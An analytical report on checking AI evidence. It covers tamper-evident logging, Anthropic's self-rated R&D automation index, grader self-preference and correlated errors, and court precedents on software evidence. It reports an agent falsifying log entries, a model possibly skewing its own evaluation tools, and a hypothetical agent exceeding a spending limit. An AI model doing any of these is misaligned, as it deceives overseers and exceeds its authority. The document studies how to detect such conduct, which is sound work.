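The Hugging Face case suggests two protections. First, a developer can copy each log entry, as soon as it is written, to storage that no agent can change, and link the entries with hashes so that any later edit can be detected. This would guard against agents altering earlier entries, which the investigators feared but did not find. It would not have stopped the falsification they did find, because the log would also preserve entries that were false when written. To catch those, the developer needs a second recorder outside the environment that the agent might take over, such as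 one that logs network traffic, and someone has to compare the two records. OpenAI's plan of action includes new sensors on its host machines and separate network monitoring. OpenAI presents these as ways to detect intrusions, but an investigator could also use their records to check whether a transcript is true.

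## Anthropic's research automation figures: models that rate their own developer's work

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the figure depends on Claude's judgement of its own work. Similarly, the Hugging Face investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol help analyse its own transcripts.

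### How Anthropic builds the index

Anthropic describes the measure, its R&D Automation Index, as a prototype. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company drew on internal work records, including Slack messages, and used a six-level scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3, it "collaborates", performing large portions of the task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no human involved. Anthropic found no work at this level in any area it measured.

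More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude "also" collaborates on about 90% of staff's work, but the 90% includes the 26%, so roughly two-thirds of the work is in the collaborative category. The index depends heavily on where the raters draw the line between "close direction" and "supervision". If an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run is slow, changes one step of its plan and approves the fix, two careful people could disagree about whether Claude led that task.

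Small rating errors at this boundary can noticeably change the index. Suppose that exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and that the raters wrongly promote one in ten collaborative tasks to "leads" but make no other mistakes. An index of 26% would then mean a true share of about 19%. The records may also overstate Claude's share, because an agent leaves a log of everything it does, while two researchers who solve a problem in conversation may leave no record.

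Rater bias is a weaker explanation for the rise since February than for the level. Raters who promoted tasks too freely in August should have done so in February too, unless there was little collaborative work to promote then. Otherwise, bias can explain the rise only if it grew over those six months, perhaps because Anthropic changed the rating model or because agents were writing more of the records.

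Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable figures, but acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Other numbers in the announcement show how little of this work people can check. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 high-priority cases, or one flagged transcript in 2,000, reach a person. From those cases, reviewers can identify false alarms but not what the automated systems missed.

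Anthropic had reported a similar problem in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Short of time, staff had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it, but did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. An outsider could check the model's work by inspecting the repaired software and running it again. The index is harder to check because there is no agreed right answer for who led a task.

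### METR's objections in May

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of automated research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher, and that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research in any field was therefore very low. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees that METR had already criticised in its sabotage review.

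This time METR had seen the survey's questions, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May, lists further faults. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months at 45% therefore gave the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. A heading also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards a reassuring reply.

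METR also found a counting error in Anthropic's report that none of the 16 ended up believing the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five employees it had followed up with never directly answered the question, so the claim was confirmed for only 15 of the 16. METR dropped this objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR had also worried that the follow-up conversations had pressured employees. It saw only summaries of them, so it could not fully check this, though it had no reason to think the pressure was strong.

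METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had had only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field.

One of METR's objections is that progress could still accelerate enormously if AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the direction. Much of that work would be at AL4, so the 26% figure matters even though Anthropic found no work at AL5.

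### METR's findings in November

By August, Anthropic was less sure that the risk was small. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Doubling matters because, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

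METR investigated from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It published the resulting study on 5 November, along with its review of the August report's section on automated research.

METR's main measurement relied on benchmark scores, not on Claude's opinion of its own work. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that, since October 2025, scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no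 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Benchmarks cover tasks with answers that are easy to check, and METR warned that they may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier rate may also have been unusually slow, which would make the change look larger. The result also depends on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, so outsiders cannot reproduce the data that make the acceleration convincing. As thezvi points out, a reader with only the public models could argue for one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate.

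METR was much less certain what caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and its best guess was that about 80% came from Anthropic's use of AI. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

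The index and the study are consistent only if Claude's help speeds up research even when Claude isn't leading. The acceleration dates from about October 2025, but four months later Claude still led less than 1% of the work. METR's interviews support this reading, because staff said research was advancing mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions. The share of collaborative work may therefore have been a better indicator of the early acceleration than the 26% figure is.

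METR's review called it only plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thought the company already seemed to have done so. Some of the disagreement with Anthropic may be about dates, since METR's estimate includes at least one model that finished training after the August report. The definition also matters. If AI accounts for 80% of the additional speed, AI alone makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, somewhat below the threshold of two years' progress in one, though the uncertainty easily covers both sides of it.

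Readers cannot do much to settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. In its own statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposts in German, METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to accept METR's interpretation as well as its facts, which would matter less if the evidence clearly pointed one way.

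According to thezvi, METR's team had not foreseen substantial acceleration. This is somewhat reassuring because it makes METR less likely to have read its own expectations into ambiguous data.

### Do model graders favour their own kind?

Researchers have known since at least 2024 that language models can often recognise text they wrote and tend to rate it highly. This does not prove bias, because a strong model's answer may be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They had models from several families compare answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, where correctness could be checked. Much of the capable models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when stronger models were wrong, they were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own incorrect answers. Having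 the models reason at length before judging reduced this tendency.

A model acting as a judge can also be biased towards models related to it. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li and colleagues trained models on text from one language model and had a related model judge the results. The judge favoured models trained on its own output, and also those trained on the output of another model in its family.

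An unbiased grader may still make the same mistakes as the model it grades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models make the same errors, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

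These experiments give good reason not to treat a second Claude's agreement as an independent opinion, although none of them tested Anthropic's index, and deciding who led a task is different from choosing the better of two answers. For example, if one Claude rates 1,000 tasks and another agrees with 980 of the ratings, it would be a mistake to report that the ratings are 98% accurate.

### When a source vouches for itself

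Philosophers have studied a more general form of this mistake. William Alston's "Epistemic Circularity" (1986) considers how someone could show that sense perception is reliable. You might list a hundred occasions on which you seemed to see a tree and a tree was there. You know that the trees were there only because you looked, so the argument depends on your eyesight. It is still not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because none of its premises states that your eyesight is reliable. Alston thought such an argument could justify its conclusion if perception really is reliable. But it does not help someone who doubts that it is.

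Jonathan Vogel's "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000) illustrates the problem with a driver named Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. The gauge reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. She repeats this many times and infers that the gauge is reliable, though she would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge. Vogel's target was reliabilism, a theory on which, roughly, a belief counts as knowledge if it is true and a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to be reliable, the theory seems to imply that Roxanne knows it is, although she has never checked the tank. Vogel called this bootstrapping and thought it plainly illegitimate.

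James Van Cleve replied in 2003 that a ban on such reasoning leads to scepticism. If we had to establish that a source was reliable before using it, we would need a second source to support the first, then a third to support the second, and we could never begin. This is a good defence of trusting perception or memory, because nobody can test them without relying on them. It is a much weaker defence of Roxanne's trust in her fuel gauge, which she could check with a dipstick. The same is true of Anthropic, which can check Claude's ratings against something other than Claude.

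### What a pass is worth

An invented example makes the effect of shared errors easy to calculate. Claude writes 1,000 analysis programs, 100 of which have a serious fault. A grader catches 90% of the faulty programs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It therefore passes 10 faulty programs and 855 sound ones, so about 1.2% of the programs that pass are faulty.

Now suppose half of the faults come from an error that the grader shares, such as a wrong assumption about a statistical test, so it never detects them. All 50 of those programs pass, along with 5 of the other 50 faulty ones, and the chance that a passing program is faulty rises to about 6.0%. The table shows the results with more graders, counting only programs that every grader passes. Apart from the shared faults, the graders make their mistakes independently.

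| Graders | Faulty programs passed | Sound programs passed | Chance that a passing program is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with no shared faults | 10 | 855 | About 1.2% |
| One, with half of the faults shared | 55 | 855 | About 6.0% |
| Two of the same family, with half shared | 50.5 | 812 | About 5.9% |
| Three of the same family, with half shared | 50 | 772 | About 6.1% |
| One of the same family and one unrelated | 5.5 | 812 | About 0.7% |
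| Two fully independent | 1 | 812 | About 0.1% |

Adding a second grader from the same family barely changes the result, and adding a third makes it slightly worse. Programs with a shared fault always pass, while each extra grader rejects some sound programs, so faulty programs make up a larger share of those that pass. Adding one unrelated grader helps far more, even though it is no more accurate on ordinary faults.

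The developer might not notice the difference between the first two rows. If it measured the grader only on faults outside the shared half, it would correctly find a 90% detection rate and wrongly infer that a pass left a 1.2% risk.

### Checks that break the circle

For the 26% figure, the most direct check is for people to rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. A sample of 400 would give the share to within about four percentage points either way, enough to distinguish 26% from the 19% in the earlier example. The raters should work from the records and not be the people who did the tasks. METR has good reasons to distrust workers' impressions. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR has also questioned the size of the gains in a later survey of 349 technical workers. Its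 *Featured Research* summarises the result as a median self-reported increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff inside Anthropic would be well placed to draw the sample, so that the company did not choose the tasks.

Planted cases can measure the raters' errors with less work. Anthropic could have staff complete some tasks without AI, mix the records of those tasks with the others, and count how often Claude rates the staff-only tasks as led by Claude. Faults planted in software can also test its grader. But people can only plant faults they think of, and these may not include the ones that all Claude models share. A model may also take more care with a case it recognises as planted.

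An unrelated model would help find some of those shared faults. Anthropic would be reluctant to send its Slack messages to a competitor, but it could run another developer's open-weight model on its own machines. This would still fall short of the last row of the table, because Kim and colleagues found that the best models often make the same errors.

Physical and financial records are hardest for a grader's opinions to distort, because payroll and computing bills are the same whether or not Claude rates the work correctly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that include the share of research spending that goes to capital, and METR's May review recommended that Anthropic track its spending on research inputs. METR's study used computing data to reject faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. But a bill shows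 only what a company paid for, and Anthropic could spend heavily on agents whose work its researchers then had to redo. The records would therefore support a human sample but not replace it.

The law does not yet require these checks routinely, so Anthropic can decide which to run and whether to publish a result that contradicts its own models' ratings. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

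## DNA software in New Jersey: experts who rely on material the court has not seen

A criminal court can order a check that a company would not choose for itself. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the disputed evidence came from TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of DNA. In 2017 two gunmen fired into a group in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Pickett and another man nearby and found two handguns and a ski mask along their routes. The samples from the guns did not meet the criteria for traditional DNA analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele. The program linked Pickett to one of the guns and to the mask.

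DNA mixtures are hard to interpret because each person may leave two, one or none of their genetic variants at a given location, and different people's variants can overlap. TrueAllele uses a statistical model to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated person did. Nobody can check this ratio against a true value, as they can check a breathalyser reading against a blood test, because it depends on the model's assumptions.

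New Jersey's criminal courts then used the *Frye* test, which requires a method to be generally accepted in its scientific field. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days that TrueAllele was reliable. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the program's source code (the instructions programmers write) and the records of its development. Cybergenetics said the code was a trade secret.

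The company offered an inspection, but the two sides could not agree on terms. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, would have had to work under supervision and take notes by hand. Any mishandling of the material, even if negligent, would have carried automatic liability of $1,000,000. Perlin himself estimated that reading the 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. Adams wanted to run and test the code as well as read it. The defence proposed sealed filings, a ban on sharing the code with anyone who had an interest in a competing product, and civil and criminal sanctions for wilful violations.

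The trial judge refused access, but the Appellate Division reversed and ordered disclosure under a protective order. A defendant seeking access must show a particular need for it. The judge weighs whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific the request is; how the court can protect the company's property; and anything unusual about the case.

Prosecutors had pointed to 36 validation studies and to rulings from other states. But only seven of the studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. None of the studies checked whether the source code correctly carried out the published method. Upturn, which had submitted a brief, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every cited study. Many of the other courts had relied on Perlin's testimony, on his studies and on one another.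 The Appellate Division was right to discount their rulings, because the eighteen refusals of access were based on much the same evidence and so were not independent findings.

The court's best example of a hidden fault came from FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. FST had also passed validation studies, but a review of its source code showed that it dropped some genetic locations from its calculation without notifying the user.

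Its other example, the program STRmix, is weaker. The court wrote that a coding error had produced false results in sixty cases, but it also cited a newspaper report that the original and corrected ratios appeared to be the same. It accepted that testing, not reading the code, had first revealed the errors. STRmix (2021) published corrections to several of the briefs in the case. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code ruling* (2021) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information. In a later case, *State v. Caneiro*, the State of New Jersey accused Mats Heimdahl, one of the computer scientists who had advised the court in *Pickett*, of mischaracterising such examples in both cases.

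### Two federal courts admit similar evidence

A month later, a federal appeals court took a more favourable view of the software. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Chief Judge Sutton (2021) reversed a trial judge who had excluded STRmix evidence. Police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1 in favour of Gissantaner having contributed to the DNA on the pistol, though his share was only 7%, or eight or nine cells. Sutton pointed out that the ratio does not show how the cells got there, which could have been through a handshake with the roommate.

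The trial judge had wanted studies by people independent of STRmix's developers. Sutton held that the rule does not require them, because peer reviewers provide some independence. He also noted that in one study STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. He left any remaining doubts about small samples to cross-examination.

*Gissantaner* does not directly contradict *Pickett*, because Gissantaner's lawyers did not object on appeal to their access to STRmix's source code. But *Pickett* had cited the trial judge's ruling in *Gissantaner* to support independent review, and Sutton's decision undermined that support.

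A real conflict arose over TrueAllele itself when Circuit Judge Bove (2026) held, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, that the program was reliable enough for a federal trial although the defence had not seen its source code. The defence did have the algorithm, a log of code changes, a computer running the program and about 27,000 DNA profiles for testing. Bove wrote that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device", referring to the 1993 Supreme Court decision that governs expert evidence in federal courts.

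| | *Pickett* | *Gissantaner* | *Anderson* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | TrueAllele | STRmix | TrueAllele |
| Question on appeal | Must the defence see the code before the judge rules on reliability? | Is the evidence reliable enough to admit? | Is it reliable enough without access to the code? |
| Do computer scientists have to accept the program? | Their view counts alongside that of DNA specialists | No; criticism from some of them does not defeat general acceptance | No; the relevant field is forensic DNA |
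| Result | Access under a protective order | Admissible | Admissible |

Bove's court also hears federal appeals from New Jersey, so a defendant there may have a stronger claim to the code in state court than in federal court.

The evidence in *Anderson* was better than in *Pickett* in one respect. Five programs from other developers had analysed the same DNA and produced similar ratios, which is more informative than another study by Perlin, although Cybergenetics ran the comparison. The government's expert also put the error rate in this case at about one in 146 trillion, but that figure deserves less weight because it is a form of circular evidence. The expert based it on the strength of the ratio that TrueAllele had calculated, so it may describe the chance of a coincidence if the program works, but it can hardly measure the chance that the program is faulty.

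An expert would usually learn less from a language model's source code, because the model's behaviour depends mainly on weights that nobody can read line by line. The closest equivalent of what Anderson's lawyers had would be the right to test the version in dispute, with a record of what the developer had changed.

### What the federal rules let an expert rely on

The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) requires the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the expertise will help the jury or judge, the testimony is based on enough facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The party does not have to show that the expert is right. In assessing reliability, judges often consider whether the method can be tested, its error rate, the standards that govern it, peer review, and acceptance in the field.

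The 2023 amendment reworded the fourth requirement to stress that an opinion must not go further than its basis allows. An AI evaluator might therefore be allowed to testify that a model did not break out of a test network in 300 attempts, but not that it could never do so. According to the committee's notes, an opinion is inadmissible if its basis is insufficient, but if the basis is sufficient and has gaps, the other side can challenge those gaps at trial.

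Rule 703 allows experts to rely on facts that would be inadmissible on their own, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on facts of that kind. The committee's example was a doctor who makes life-and-death decisions using nurses' reports, X-rays and what patients and relatives say. The committee thought the rule would not cover an "accidentologist" who used bystanders' statements to work out where two cars had collided. Even when reliance is reasonable, Rule 702 requires the judge to decide whether the expert has enough information.

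Under Rule 703, the side that calls an expert may disclose otherwise inadmissible facts to the jury only if their value in helping the jury assess the expert's opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. This restriction protects the opposing side from inadmissible evidence reaching the jury through an expert, but it does not entitle the expert to hide the facts from that side.

Rule 705 lets an expert state an opinion without first setting out the facts behind it, but the court may require the expert to disclose them on cross-examination. According to Bove, a trial judge can exclude all the testimony of an expert who refuses.

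In civil cases, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally requires an expert whom a party has retained to testify to provide a written report before trial. The report must give the expert's opinions, the reasons for them, and the facts or data the expert "considered", which covers more than what the expert relied on. If an evaluator read 1,000 transcripts and based a conclusion on 50 of them, the other side can ask about the remaining 950. A party that fails to disclose this information may be unable to use the expert's evidence unless the failure was harmless or substantially justified.

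Rule 703 allows an evaluator to rely on a developer's confidential records if other evaluators would reasonably do so. But the rule is not a reason for the evaluator or the developer to withhold those records from an opponent who has to test the evaluator's opinion.

### When a court can override a confidentiality agreement

A privilege is a legal right to withhold evidence that a court could otherwise require, such as a client's right to keep communications with a lawyer private. Rule 501, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, leaves federal privileges to the common law unless the Constitution, a federal statute or the Supreme Court's rules provide otherwise. In a civil case, state law governs privilege on claims that arise under state law. The rule does not list contracts as a source of privilege, so two companies cannot create one by agreeing to keep something secret.

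An evaluator whose contract forbids publishing a transcript may therefore have to produce it under a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. One of OpenAI's published contract excerpts allows for this. Trade secrets have a somewhat stronger claim to protection. New Jersey gives their owners a statutory privilege to withhold them, unless doing so would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice.

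Civil Rule 45 protects people who receive a subpoena. A judge must cancel or modify a subpoena that demands privileged material if no exception or waiver applies. If it demands trade secrets or other confidential research or commercial information, the judge may cancel or modify it. The judge may instead order disclosure under conditions if the side that wants the material shows a substantial need that it cannot meet another way without undue hardship, and ensures reasonable compensation for the recipient.

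The same choice applies to experts whom neither side has hired, if their opinion or information does not describe the specific events in dispute and comes from a study that no party requested. METR could therefore ask for protection if a party to a suit over a single accident wanted its general views on time horizons. It would have a weaker case if Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack and wanted the investigators' evidence, because their report describes that attack.

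### Protective orders and private inspection

In *Pickett*, the Appellate Division looked to a model protective order for patent cases in the federal court for Northern California, where companies often litigate over valuable software. The model order lets experts print portions of the code for analysis and includes no automatic financial liability. Neither side had found a case with terms as strict as those Cybergenetics wanted. A court can punish people who break its order, so it does not need to make every expert risk $1,000,000.

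The judge can instead read the material privately, or *in camera*. This often works well for deciding whether a document is privileged or relevant, but it works poorly for deciding whether complicated evidence is correct, because the judge may lack the expertise and no opposing expert is there to object. A judge with far less training than Pickett's expert would have much the same difficulty reading 170,000 lines of code alone as the expert would with a pencil.

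An independent expert can supply the training. In an earlier case, New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered the maker of a breathalyser to disclose its source code for independent review, and the reviewers found significant errors. But courts can misjudge an expert's independence. The trial judge in *Gissantaner* appointed two experts, and one turned out to be president of the firm that employed the defence expert.

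### Evidence that the state classifies

A judge cannot solve the problem with an ordinary protective order when the evidence is classified. In criminal cases, the US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors ask the judge for permission to delete classified details from documents they owe the defence, or to replace them with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. They can make the request in a written statement that only the judge sees. The defence then has to rely on the judge to recognise which details would help it, even though the judge does not know its strategy.

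The defendant has better protection if the dispute is over using classified information at trial. The judge holds a hearing and may accept a substitute for the information only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence. If the judge rejects the substitute and the government still blocks disclosure, the judge can dismiss charges, exclude a witness or decide the issue against the government.

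In civil suits, which that Act does not cover, the US government can claim the state secrets privilege. If the court upholds the privilege, neither side can use the evidence, and a plaintiff who needed it may lose the case.

Unlike the American statute, the UK's Justice and Security Act 2013 allows a court in certain civil cases to hold a closed material procedure, in which the judge considers sensitive national security evidence that one party and its lawyers never see. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the excluded party's interests. After seeing the secret material, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that party without permission.

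The excluded party can therefore lose because of evidence it had no chance to answer. It may get a summary, and the judge may see more of the truth than if the evidence had been left out. But suppose the secret evidence is a source's report that the excluded party met an arms dealer in Paris on 3 May. The special advocate can question the source's reliability but cannot ask the excluded party where they were that day, even if nobody else knows.

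### A hypothetical suit over an AI agent

In this hypothetical, a small company lets an AI agent handle its invoices. The agent ignores a spending limit and sends the company's savings to a fraudster, and the company sues the developer in a US federal court. Months earlier, a private evaluator had published a report finding that the agent had exceeded its authority in 18 of 300 tests. The evaluator had read all 300 transcripts in full, but the developer redacted most of them before publication. The company wants to use the report.

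The company could first offer the report alone, to prove that the agent tends to exceed its authority. The developer would object that the report is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it says. The company might call the report a routine business record, but a published analysis full of judgements is a poor fit for that exception. It would do better to offer the report to show that the developer had been warned, because a warning can matter whether or not it was correct. If the developer had endorsed the finding in a system card, the company could also argue that the developer had adopted it as its own.

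The transcripts raise a separate question, because an AI agent is not a person making a statement. The federal rules committee has drafted a Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence. The draft was out for public comment when Furman (2025) described the committee's work in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

The company could also call the evaluator as an expert witness. The evaluator would have to show that the 300 tests were a sound sample, that the scoring was reliable, and that the tested version was close enough to the one that lost the money. The redactions would not bar the testimony, since the evaluator had read the full text and a protective order could give both sides' experts the same access. The company would not need the evaluator's copies, because it could demand the transcripts directly from the developer, which is a party to the case. If the developer withheld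 them, it would have little ground to object that the basis for the evaluator's opinion was hidden.

The judge's decision would be harder if the evaluator had also read only the redacted transcripts. Suppose the redacted passages might show that a user had approved the payments in ten of the 18 cases. The rate could then be 8 in 300 instead of 18 in 300, and the judge would have to decide whether the evaluator had enough data to give any opinion about how often the agent misbehaves.

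Finally, the company could hire a computer science professor who had read the report but none of the transcripts. Rule 703 might allow the professor to rely on the report if researchers in the field reasonably rely on such reports, and under the committee's notes to Rule 702, an expert's data can include the reliable opinions of other experts. But the professor would need to add some analysis, such as comparing the tests with the agent's actions on the day of the loss. A professor who only repeated the evaluator's finding would be relaying hearsay, and could not answer questions about how the evaluator had scored a transcript.

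In a criminal case, the defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses may impose a further limit. The US Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that an expert who repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion is using them for their truth if they support the opinion only when true. The right applies if the statements are also "testimonial", which depends largely on why the analyst made them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists an update on the decision and Rule 703 for the committee's May meeting.

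The company could get the report admitted more easily if it came from a public body such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Rule 803(8), in the U.S. Code's *Rule 803*, exempts certain records of public offices from the hearsay rule. In a civil case, the exception covers factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, which can include conclusions and opinions based on the facts. The author need not testify. The developer could still argue that a voluntary test was not such an investigation, or show that the source of the information or other circumstances made the report untrustworthy. In a criminal case, only the defendant could use this part of the rule to introduce such findings.

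The exception would not make everything in CAISI's report admissible. If the report repeated a customer's account of another loss, the company would need a separate exception for that account. The company could use the developer's statements against the developer, but the developer could not use the report to introduce its own assurances about how it had trained the agent. Federal departments also restrict when their employees may testify, so the developer might have to challenge the findings without being able to question the people who made them.

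## The Post Office Horizon cases: a computer's record as proof

Pickett's lawyers had an expert who could explain why a fault in TrueAllele might matter. Few of the sub-postmasters whom the British Post Office prosecuted over its Horizon accounting system had that kind of help, and the courts presumed that Horizon worked. Sub-postmasters ran local branches under contract, and Horizon kept their accounts. The Post Office introduced the system in 1999, and Fujitsu maintained it. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the Post Office secured convictions against over 700 sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2015. It usually brought these prosecutions itself, so the alleged victim was also the investigator, the prosecutor and the owner of the disputed record.

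### How a shortfall became proof of theft

Horizon recorded each sale, deposit and withdrawal and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. Suppose the figure was £12,000 and the sub-postmaster counted £9,000. Either £3,000 had gone missing or Horizon's figure was wrong, perhaps because it had recorded one deposit twice. The accounts would show the same £3,000 shortfall in both cases.

Prosecutors treated the shortfall as proof of a loss. When a sub-postmaster replied that no money was missing, prosecutors answered that Horizon was reliable, which was the point in dispute. The argument was circular in the same way as Roxanne's trust in her fuel gauge. Avoiding this circularity required a record that Horizon had not produced, such as a customer's bank statement or a paper deposit slip.

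In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison. The prosecution had no direct evidence that she had taken any money. Its barrister told the jury that Horizon had to be fairly robust and that Misra would have noticed a real computer problem.

Even a system that is usually right can be poor evidence in the cases that reach court, because investigators pick branches for their shortfalls, not at random. In an invented example, 10,000 branches each close their accounts 12 times a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 2,000, or 60 a year. If theft causes another 60, any given shortfall is as likely to be false as real, even though the software gets 99.95% of the accounts right.

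Guilty pleas often only appeared to corroborate Horizon. A sub-postmaster who could not explain a shortfall might sign accounts that hid it, and so commit false accounting over money that had never existed. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge.

In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), a civil case brought by 555 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. He also found that the original version was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's data without the sub-postmaster knowing. He rejected the statistical argument by the Post Office's expert that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses. Fujitsu's own records of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing, were important evidence against Horizon. The Post Office spent more than £100 million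 of public money fighting the claimants, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal asked whether Horizon's data had been essential to each prosecution and whether there was independent evidence of an actual loss. It quashed 39 of the 42 convictions and upheld the three in which it did not consider Horizon's reliability essential. The court held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall as a certain loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

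Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data were always accurate. Solicitors Journal adds that, on the evidence given to the inquiry, the Post Office knew of faults that an operator could not have seen and did not tell the sub-postmasters it was prosecuting. What the barrister told Misra's jury about how such faults appear was therefore wrong.

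### The English presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party offering a computer record in a criminal case to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the record inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the record.

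The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal in 1997, and the Post Office had supported the change in the commission's consultation. Solicitors Journal cites the barrister Paul Marshall's view that the commission relied on the false beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 without replacing it. Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

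A defendant can rebut the presumption by pointing to evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the record is reliable. But whoever runs the system usually holds that evidence. Cen and colleagues describe the same Catch-22 in disputes over AI.

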